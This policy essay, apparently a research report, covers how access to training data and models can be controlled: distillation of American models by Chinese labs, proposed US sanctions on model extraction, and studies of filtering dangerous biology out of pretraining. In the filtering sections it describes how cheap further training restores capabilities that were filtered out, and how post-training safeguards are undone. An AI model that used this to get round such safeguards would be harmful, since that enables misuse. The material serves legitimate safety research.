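Access to a strong model is in some ways much easier to withhold than a book or a web page. The teacher model runs on its owner's machines, and the owner sees each request, decides whom to serve and can stop at any time. Copied answers also lose their value sooner than copied text. A newspaper archive copied in 2020 is still worth having, but answers from a 2024 model are of little use to a developer trying to catch up with the models of late 2026. Lambert expected Claude's lead in agentic work, which made it an attractive teacher in February, to become less distinctive within months. A company that shuts out its rivals today therefore also denies them the newer answers they will soon want.

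But these companies make their money by selling their models' answers. Toner warned that many of the measures they might take against distillation would also block ordinary customers. A House committee found that Chinese companies kept their access to American models even after the developers tightened their controls, according to ASIS International. Lambert thinks that stopping distillation completely is almost impossible as long as developers sell access to their best models directly, and that restricting chips would achieve far more. The slip at Z.ai suggests that partial success is possible. To do much better, a company would have to offer its best model only inside its own products, or limit it to internal use and a few chosen customers. Either choice would mean giving up a good part of its income.

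Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this lever. SCSP cites scores on Epoch AI's combined index of 158 for Kimi K3, which is open-weight, and 163 for Claude Fable 5. A developer that OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned away can run K3 on its own machines, see its output probabilities and keep it indefinitely. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo 3 and another open project found it hard to update their methods to use stronger teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often worked better.

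American developers use this route as well. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then used text from Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from a Chinese model in this way, while the terms of GPT and Claude forbade it to do the same with those American models. If K2.5 had itself learned from Claude, as the agencies allege of Moonshot's models generally, then some of Claude's ability reached an American competitor through a Chinese company. Anthropic's contract binds its own customers, but not developers who learn from a customer's model. To withhold an ability by contract, a developer has to keep it from every company that publishes its own models, since any one of them can pass it on to the others.

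Open teachers help a developer match the best open model but not go much further, so some company has to reach that level first. If that company relies on closed American models, cutting off its access slows everyone who learns from its releases. If the Zyphra researcher is right that it can manage with experts and reinforcement learning, cutting off its access has little effect. The supply of open teachers is also less secure than it looks. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered, so a few Chinese companies could end up with power over the many developers who now learn from their models.

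*Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, from Interconnected, another newsletter on Chinese technology, expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback. It argues that independent laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai would suffer most, because companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have large stores of data from their own users. This fits the evidence so far, since two independent laboratories have reported trouble.

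Even a temporary setback for China might be worthwhile. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen if American companies agreed to slow down for safety. Among the things China draws from America, they single out distillation because it plausibly matters a good deal and looks fixable. In that situation, a few extra months would matter because the leaders could use them to pause without losing their lead.

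Controlling access to their models thus gives leading AI companies real power over followers, but it doesn't let anyone constrain the leaders themselves. They distil their own larger models, so a rule barring all outsiders from Claude would not change Anthropic's training. Nor would it benefit the writers whose books Claude was trained on. And companies decide whom to shut out based on their own commercial interests, unless a government tells them whom to exclude.

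## Can governments control the sale and export of training data?

The United States already bars companies from selling some personal data to China, but the ban covers hardly any of the material that AI developers pay for. One proposal would extend the ban to that material. Other American proposals target Chinese companies that distil American models. In October 2026, China drafted controls on exports of its AI technology.

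### What the Data Security Program covers

In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which tells the Attorney General to prohibit or restrict dealings that would give "countries of concern" access to Americans' personal data in bulk or to government-related data (U.S. Department of Justice, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*). The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions with foreigners. The Justice Department published its final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, in January 2025, and the resulting Data Security Program took effect that April.

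*Sensitive personal data*, section 202.249 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists six classes of data. The program covers each class only above a threshold, counted over twelve months.

| Class | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Personal identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number | 100,000 people |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
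| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Genomes and similar biological data | 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for the rest |

Above these thresholds, a data broker may not sell the data to a Chinese buyer, even with the names removed. Hiring, investment and vendor contracts that would give a Chinese company access to the data must meet security requirements. Violators face civil and criminal penalties.

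Section 202.249 excludes data that "does not relate to an individual", even if it is a trade secret. The program would stop a vendor from selling a Chinese developer the records of 20,000 American patients to train a medical model, but not from selling 2,000 invented cases with a doctor's solutions and marking scheme, which the developer might value more. The exclusion makes sense for a program meant to protect Americans from spying and blackmail, but it leaves most of what Surge or Mercor sells outside the rule.

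### Extending the program to custom training data

Dagher wants the president to sign a new order under IEEPA declaring the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency. The Justice Department would then add a rule to the program listing the kinds of data covered, from expert-written reasoning traces to practice environments, and the Chinese developers that no one may sell them to. Vendors would have to find out who owns any other customer and what it will train with the data, and would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs. Open-source environments and publicly available datasets would stay exempt.

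The main legal obstacle is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which bars presidents from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act against trade in "information or informational materials". Congress meant to keep sanctions from cutting off books, films and news. In 2020, judges relied partly on the amendment to block the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok, because the app carries such materials.

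Dagher would get around the exemption by regulating the service of making data to a customer's specification. The existing program already reads the exemption narrowly. Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Information or informational materials*, limits it to expressive material such as publications and artworks, and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". Treasury sanctions rules have also long denied the exemption to works that don't yet exist when the parties make the deal, as would be the case with most custom orders.

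This argument is stronger for a simulated office program with an automatic grader, which is plainly functional, than for a lawyer's written explanation of why a contract clause is void, which is prose that a law journal could print. The narrow reading is also the Justice Department's own, and since 2024 American courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Tasks that a vendor sells from a catalogue to several developers are hard to classify, because they are neither available to the general public nor made for one customer. A vendor could try to move its Chinese business to such tasks.

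### Would it work because the sellers are few?

Dagher thinks enforcement is practical because data vendors have a handful of well-known customers, while a company that sells access to a chatbot has millions. He also expects help from whistleblowers. Existing law offers bounties of 10% to 30%, from a $300 million pool, to people who report IEEPA violations, and the vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who might notice a violation.

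This argument is convincing for direct sales by the big American firms. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), a New York Post story, names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors that reportedly work for Chinese laboratories. They also work for the Pentagon, and Representative Michael McCaul told King that they must stop serving China if they want government contracts. Washington could set that condition as a buyer, without a new export rule. A vendor that earns as little in China as Mercor reportedly does would probably drop its Chinese customers rather than risk prosecution.

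Copies are harder to stop because a practice task is just files, and anyone who has them can use them. Hackers have already broken into Mercor. In China, according to 虎嗅网, some data companies steal data, intercept what passes through model interfaces, and sell developers practice packs drawn from the same source as the tests their models will face. However, a developer that trains on stolen tasks gets old ones, without the custom repeat orders that Dagher considers most valuable.

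A Chinese developer could also buy through a company in a third country. Under the Data Security Program, an American who sells covered data to a buyer in such a country must make the buyer promise not to pass it on to a country of concern, and must report any known breach of that promise. *US DPA Attachment 2*, a contract from the advertising-technology company Adagio, bars the foreign recipient from reselling, sublicensing or leasing the data to those countries. Vendors could easily copy this clause, but a vendor that has sold 2,000 tasks to a firm in Singapore would struggle to find out which model was trained on them.

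Subsidiaries may be the largest gap. Hovde reports that some American companies run labelling operations in China specifically to serve Chinese buyers, and that much of this activity is outside the Commerce Department's authority. The Chinese government encourages these operations with low-interest loans and cheap offices, and it sometimes requires Chinese AI companies to use data processed on the mainland. The Data Security Program applies to American companies and their foreign branches, but it applies to a separately incorporated subsidiary only if Americans knowingly direct its sales. If a rule on training data followed the same model, prosecutors would have to prove who at headquarters directed which sales.

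Some sellers aren't American. Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the business, increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo, a reporter for The Information. Hovde thinks Indian companies are well placed to meet demand for specialised datasets. Unless their own governments adopted similar rules, Appen and the Indian companies could take the orders that American vendors had to refuse.

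China is also building its own supply of training data. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes two platforms, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, which pay teachers, engineers, architects and writers 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) a task to show how they would, for example, assess a company's profits or draft legal advice. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to do more of this work, including for reinforcement learning. The American prices in Barber and Denain start at $200 a task, but they cover a finished product with a tested grader, and a professional's answer is only one part of that. The quality of the Chinese data is also in doubt, since 虎嗅网 reports that some vendors advertise experts who only lend their names.

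A ban on vendor sales would therefore slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, and Dagher claims little more than that. He points out that smugglers evade the chip controls too, and that nobody takes this as a reason to export the best chips. The comparison makes his proposal look stronger than it is, because a smuggled dataset can serve every laboratory in China, while a smuggled chip serves one user at a time.

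The ban would also affect companies unevenly. It might barely affect DeepSeek, which now relies on programs to create its practice tasks, but it would probably affect ByteDance. 虎嗅网 reports that ByteDance avoids distillation, and that this policy, along with plans for a model on the ten-trillion scale, pushed it to buy data around the world. So the ban might do most harm to a company that reportedly doesn't distill American models.

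### Sanctions for copying a model's answers

US policymakers have paid more attention to distillation than to data vendors. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China jointly reported that Chinese AI progress relies heavily on capabilities extracted from American models and that American firms help supply China's training data. One of the report's five groups of recommendations is about imposing costs on illicit extraction, but none is specifically about vendors.

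The main bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the House of Representatives in April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying of a closed American model to train or improve another one. The querying must also get round access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms of service that forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, including their volume, their focus on particular abilities, and whether they coincide with another model's development.

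The bill would set up four steps.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the attackers and the networks that sell them fake accounts | State Department, with other agencies | 180 days, then routinely |
| Publish a list of attackers | State Department | None stated |
| Vote on adding them to the Entity List, along with affiliates linked by at least 50% ownership | A committee of government agencies | 210 days |
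| Freeze their property in the United States | The president | None, as this is optional |

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which nobody may export specified American items without a licence. Under the bill's provision on the list, the committee would vote only on attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. Read literally, that excludes the campaigns of 2024 to 2026 that prompted the bill, although the president could still freeze the property of the companies responsible.

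The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack, although the debate has focused on China. A French start-up that trained on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms could be listed alongside Moonshot, but an American start-up that did the same could not.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) calls a ban on distillation unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would sanction industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, and he expects even a successful crackdown only to slow Chinese progress. yam News reports a similar criticism of H.R. 8283. Critics want the bill's definition to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, because terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often.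 The bill's third test does seem too broad, since it would let a company widen the scope of federal sanctions by editing its terms.

Critics also worry that the public list could rely on AI companies' disclosures instead of verified evidence. They have some reason to, because the security agencies' own list of models that DeepSeek distilled contains dates that don't fit.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, and in June Huizenga offered its text to the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to a larger bill. It was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. The executive branch has mostly made threats. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. By October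 the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), and Hansen was still calling for that step in November.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In September 2026, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it didn't keep the company from building a model with a dangerous ability. The Entity List also couldn't easily replace Dagher's rule, because it covers goods, software and technology but generally not services.

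The government has also imposed a much broader restriction. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government was reportedly concerned about cyberattacks, not distillation, but rivals couldn't collect new answers from the models while they were off. Businesses and government users in allied countries also lost access without warning.

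### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The list includes models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists chip design. Press accounts describe only some of the 23 entries, and training data is not among those described.

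Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but the controls would apply to a company that wanted to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, and the public could comment until 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, and that open-source releases would get automatic licences.

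As drafted, the controls would do little to stop foreign developers from learning from Chinese models, since they could still query the models online and download the open-weight ones to use as teachers. That would change if Beijing stopped granting the licences automatically, and developers everywhere who depend on Chinese open-weight teachers would be affected.

Controls on training data are further off. Dagher cites a report that the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data out of China. Reuters reported talks in July with the same three companies, but about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. These could be two accounts of one consultation, and neither shows that Beijing has decided to restrict training data. If it did, it could build on an existing rule that requires Chinese companies to get a government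 security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Officials have considerable freedom to decide what counts as important.

For now, the Chinese government seems more concerned with producing data than with withholding it. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that only 1.3% of the world's web content is in Chinese, and that the government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

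### Selling data once or supplying it continuously

Countries without frontier developers, sometimes called middle powers, often hope to trade their data for access to the best models. In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, guywj argues that most such plans overlook the difference between a stock of data and a flow. A stock is a finished collection, such as an archive of satellite images. Once a developer has trained on it, the model keeps what it learned, and the seller has nothing left to withhold. A flow keeps changing, so the developer needs continued access to it.

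How much a seller can still withhold depends on how fast the data goes out of date. Suppose its value to the buyer halves every h years. A buyer who trains on the latest version and then loses access for t years is missing a share

1 − 2^(−t/h)

of the value that current data would have. If the value halves every six months, a one-year cut-off costs the buyer 75%. If it halves every ten years, the same cut-off costs less than 7%, and the buyer can afford to ignore the threat. These half-lives are invented, but real datasets probably differ at least as much.

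Ukraine's drone videos go out of date quickly, and footage from 2023 is much less useful against the electronic warfare of 2025. The country lets American partners train on millions of combat recordings without taking copies away. The arrangement also meets guywj's other condition, a single point of control, because one centre in the defence ministry can change the terms or end it. Readings from factory sensors are just as fresh, but thousands of firms hold them and none can set terms for the rest.

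Britain's health service meets both conditions better than most, since it has legal custody of records that grow every day. Even so, guywj thinks a developer might learn enough from one bulk training run to do without updates for years. The essay recommends keeping the records on the health service's own computers and making the developer's access continuous. By contrast, scientists around the world built the Protein Data Bank, the collection of protein structures on which DeepMind trained AlphaFold, because it was open. That openness made it extremely useful but left no country able to withhold it.

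guywj also ranks the stages at which a developer might use the data. Pretraining is the worst for the seller, and fine-tuning is somewhat better because developers repeat it. The best arrangement is one in which the model looks things up in a live database each time it answers, so the owner can cut it off at any moment. But that is control over how people use a finished model, and it does nothing to limit what the model learned in training. The flow that matters most to training is probably the repeat orders that developers place with data vendors.

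Drone footage is also specialised, and the makers of targeting systems need it far more than the makers of general-purpose models do. Ukraine's success is therefore weak evidence of what other middle powers could get for their data. Middle powers also depend on continued access to frontier models, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, whatever its alliances. A government that trades a continuing supply of data for such access can stop supplying the data, but the United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it can cut off the access.

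## Can leaving data out keep a dangerous ability out of a model?

Keeping a single dangerous ability, such as help with biological weapons, out of a model should be easier than slowing a rival's models across the board, which is the aim of government controls on sales and exports. A developer that drops the relevant material still has nearly all its text, and it loses little business because few customers ask for such help. Some of the most worrying data also comes from experiments that only a few specialised laboratories can run, so someone may be able to withhold it.

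Either the developer filters its own training data, or the people who produce dangerous data restrict who gets it. A developer can filter without anyone else's cooperation, but this does nothing about developers who choose not to filter. Restricting access affects all developers, provided that nobody has already published the data.

### Models that never learned the subject

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. A program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in midtraining. In the other filter, a small classifier reread the flagged midtraining documents and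 restored those it judged harmless, which cut the loss at that stage to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The team measured the effect with a multiple-choice test of biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, against 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. The filter also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though by less than the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The team saw no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

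Filtering survived further training much better than safeguards added after pretraining. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can go on training it, and a few hundred steps usually undo those safeguards. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a lot in absolute terms. They think getting good data may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the test they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

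Filtering did not prevent the models from using information supplied at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A filtered model with a search engine can therefore work with anything on the public web. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person could use the same search engine, so the model adds little. That is true of finding a paper, but a model can also explain a technical article to someone who couldn't follow it alone.

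A filtered model can still use dangerous material it is given. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could take advantage of this by connecting a filtered model to a specialist database only for vetted users. Adding a post-training safeguard made filtered models less likely to use dangerous material they were given, but no combination of defences withstood every attack tested.

### What the companies found

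Anthropic published its own experiment the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge. Accuracy actually fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on questions where guessing scores 25%. The 33% comes from counting only the part above chance:

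(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The unfiltered model knew so little that there wasn't much to remove. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The team tested its classifiers on documents that a model had written, but the one that scored best slightly raised the harmful score when the team added it as a second check on real data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

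OpenAI had a less encouraging result with a much larger model. Before releasing GPT-OSS, the company filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two models also performed about equally well in biology, and the team concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". But halving a dataset is a weak test. A fact that appeared in a thousand documents would still appear in about five hundred, which is more than a large model needs to learn it.

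Anthropic has since decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. A member of its safeguards staff said publicly that removing only the most specific information had small effects, and that removing enough to matter would probably have cut much ordinary biology and chemistry too. The company has not published these experiments, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* team, calling the big laboratories "incredibly secretive" about what they filter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes filters for personal data and adult content and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

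### Do larger models fill in the gaps?

The evidence suggests that models with up to a few billion parameters don't use the remaining text to work out what their developers removed, though larger models might. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents because models can learn from stray fragments. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from English pages that occasionally quoted it.

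The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For a model trained with whole documents filtered out, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, the most closely related subject. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often.

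Filtering produces one model with fixed gaps, which is a problem for a company that wants to serve both vetted virologists and the public. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative that Anthropic developed with the firm AE Studio. The model gets a separate group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject, and text on that subject changes only those neurons. The developer can later delete the group or leave it in place for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 possible models. Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size. Anthropic has not used the method in Claude, and it warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

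These models are still hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones, and the researchers mostly measured how well the models predicted text. Frontier models also reason at length and search the web. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining work on *Deep Ignorance*, has written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, and that open-weight models need safeguards nobody has invented yet.

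Filters also seem to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular text.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

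Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and their developers' usual safeguard is now to filter the training data. The largest test case is Evo 2, which learned from more than 9.3 trillion DNA letters, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. The institute released the model, its code and its training data.

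The exclusion worked at first. Evo 2 did poorly on tests about viruses that infect people, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Some of the same researchers then found that further training on excluded material improved the model's predictions about related viruses it had not seen. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) describes a separate study that found Evo 2 held some relevant information even before retraining. But no unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much ability the filter removed or how much the further training restored.

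*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters trained with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed about 5% of the data and left accuracy on other proteins almost unchanged. On one test, from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

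However, retraining restored almost all the lost performance for no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much bigger models. Maiwald and colleagues also put the cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter below $100, assuming that the attacker already has suitable data. That assumption is reasonable for protein models, because most of the data is public.

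That is awkward for developers who release their models openly. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some have cited filtering as a justification for open release. The institute, several of whose staff worked on the protein study, calls filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

The study does support controlling the data itself. Models trained without data on one group of viruses mostly did not make up the loss by learning from other groups, so someone without that data would have had trouble restoring the ability. However, the filtered models did gain something from the permitted data, and the tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

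### Grading biological data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues propose to control such data before it reaches the public. Their scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | None, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in a broad class of viruses | Managed access, with records of use |
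| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing facility, and only checked results would leave. Some health researchers already use patient records this way. A scientist could train a model inside the facility, but might not be allowed to take it out if it was trained on the most hazardous material.

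An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal. The rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, which many American biosafety rules leave out. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, similarly argues for restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping nearly everything else open.

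The scheme covers only newly created data. That makes it practical, since nobody can withdraw data already in public databases, but it also means it would not have protected the filters on Evo 2 or the protein models. Other countries would need to adopt similar rules, because one open database abroad would defeat the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that secure facilities with enough computing power to train models would be expensive, and they want Congress to help pay for them.

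Restricting data could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which partly answers this objection. But somebody would have to declare the outbreak significant in its first weeks, and earlier work on related viruses might still be restricted when vaccine designers wanted it.

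*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that the same filters could remove whatever a government dislikes, and that removing it from a public dataset would affect every developer who uses the dataset. Narrow definitions of what may be removed and a right of appeal would help, but only if the government respected them.

### Can synthetic data or a teacher supply what is missing?

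A model can learn a filtered subject from text written by other models. A developer may remove every dangerous document from its web data and then add trillions of tokens from a generator that learned from unfiltered text. The developer therefore has to filter the synthetic text as well, including the large part that some developers never check. People can vet a small set of seeds for synthetic text more carefully than the whole web, but this may not be enough. The SYNTH model knew some things outside its Wikipedia seeds, and it may have picked them up from its generators.

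O'Brien and colleagues tested synthetic text as a safeguard. They had a Claude model rewrite documents on the sensitive subject with false information, then added the altered documents to midtraining. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess. The result weakens the case for protecting a model simply by generating the right data.

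In distillation, whether a student model lacks an ability depends on its teacher. Rathi and Radford cite work in which a student distilled from a cleaned teacher matched a model trained only on harmless data. By the same logic, an unfiltered teacher can pass on what the student's developer left out, and anyone can use an open-weight model as the teacher. A careful developer can keep a dangerous ability out of its own model, but it can't stop other models from acquiring that ability from a less careful developer's release.

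A model can also learn a filtered-out ability through practice in fields where a program can check the results. Hacking is one such field, and a model can start practising with ordinary programming skill, which no developer would filter out. Leaving out documents about hacking is therefore unlikely to stop a strong coding model from learning to hack. In biology, by contrast, checking a result usually requires a laboratory experiment.

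Whether models can replace those experiments matters most for the top levels of the data scheme, which cover measurements of how a virus behaves. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that cells and whole organisms are too complex and noisy to predict such results reliably from genetic sequence alone. *ViroBench* (Dong, 2026), a benchmark for models of viral DNA and RNA, gives this assumption some support. The models did worse on viruses that were more recent or distant from their training data, and the variety of that data mattered more than its size. They also produced sequences that looked statistically likely but made little biological sense. Measurements generated by a model contain only what the model could already predict, however many its developer generates.

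The assumption may not last. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict some properties of viruses from sequences alone, and say that their levels would need revision if models can generalise well from such limited data. Regulators would then have to consider restricting ordinary sequences, many of which have been public for years.

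## Can an outsider check what a model was trained on?

Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for what a model was trained on. A model's parameters come with no list of sources, and few developers release their training data as the Olmo 3 team did. Lawmakers have responded by making developers publish descriptions of their data. Researchers have looked for ways to check without trusting the developer, either by testing the finished model or by rerunning parts of its training.

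### The European summary

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content on a standard form. Makers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

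The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) deliberately requires little detail. A developer ticks one of three size bands for its text data, the largest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. It names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content they supplied. It doesn't have to list individual works, and the AI Office will not check whether a particular work was used.

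The developer states whether it generated synthetic data and names any models on the market that it used to do so. It describes any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones, in general terms. Where rights holders need it, that description should cover what those models were trained on. But the developer doesn't have to disclose the amount of synthetic text, the prompts or the seed text.

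The form also exempts the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". The Commission's examples are harmless, such as captions for images. However, the Qwen team already classifies model-rewritten web pages as natural data, and a developer that wanted to report less could try to describe rewriting as cleaning. The Commission would have good reason to reject that description, since the section covers training directly on another model's outputs.

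Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four in a January 2026 search, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Two of the same three researchers run the tracker at Trinity College Dublin. The lab grades each summary on how fully it describes the data (transparency) and whether rights holders could act on it (usefulness).

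| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (PleIAs) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a mediocre disclosure. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The form calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources", which doesn't look like compliance. The company is more forthcoming about synthetic data, listing GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators, along with unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models".

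A rights holder could in principle trace synthetic training data back to its sources by reading the summaries for the models that generated it, but in practice they would soon find information missing. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but none for Sol or Terra. Its *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic doesn't list its generating models at all.

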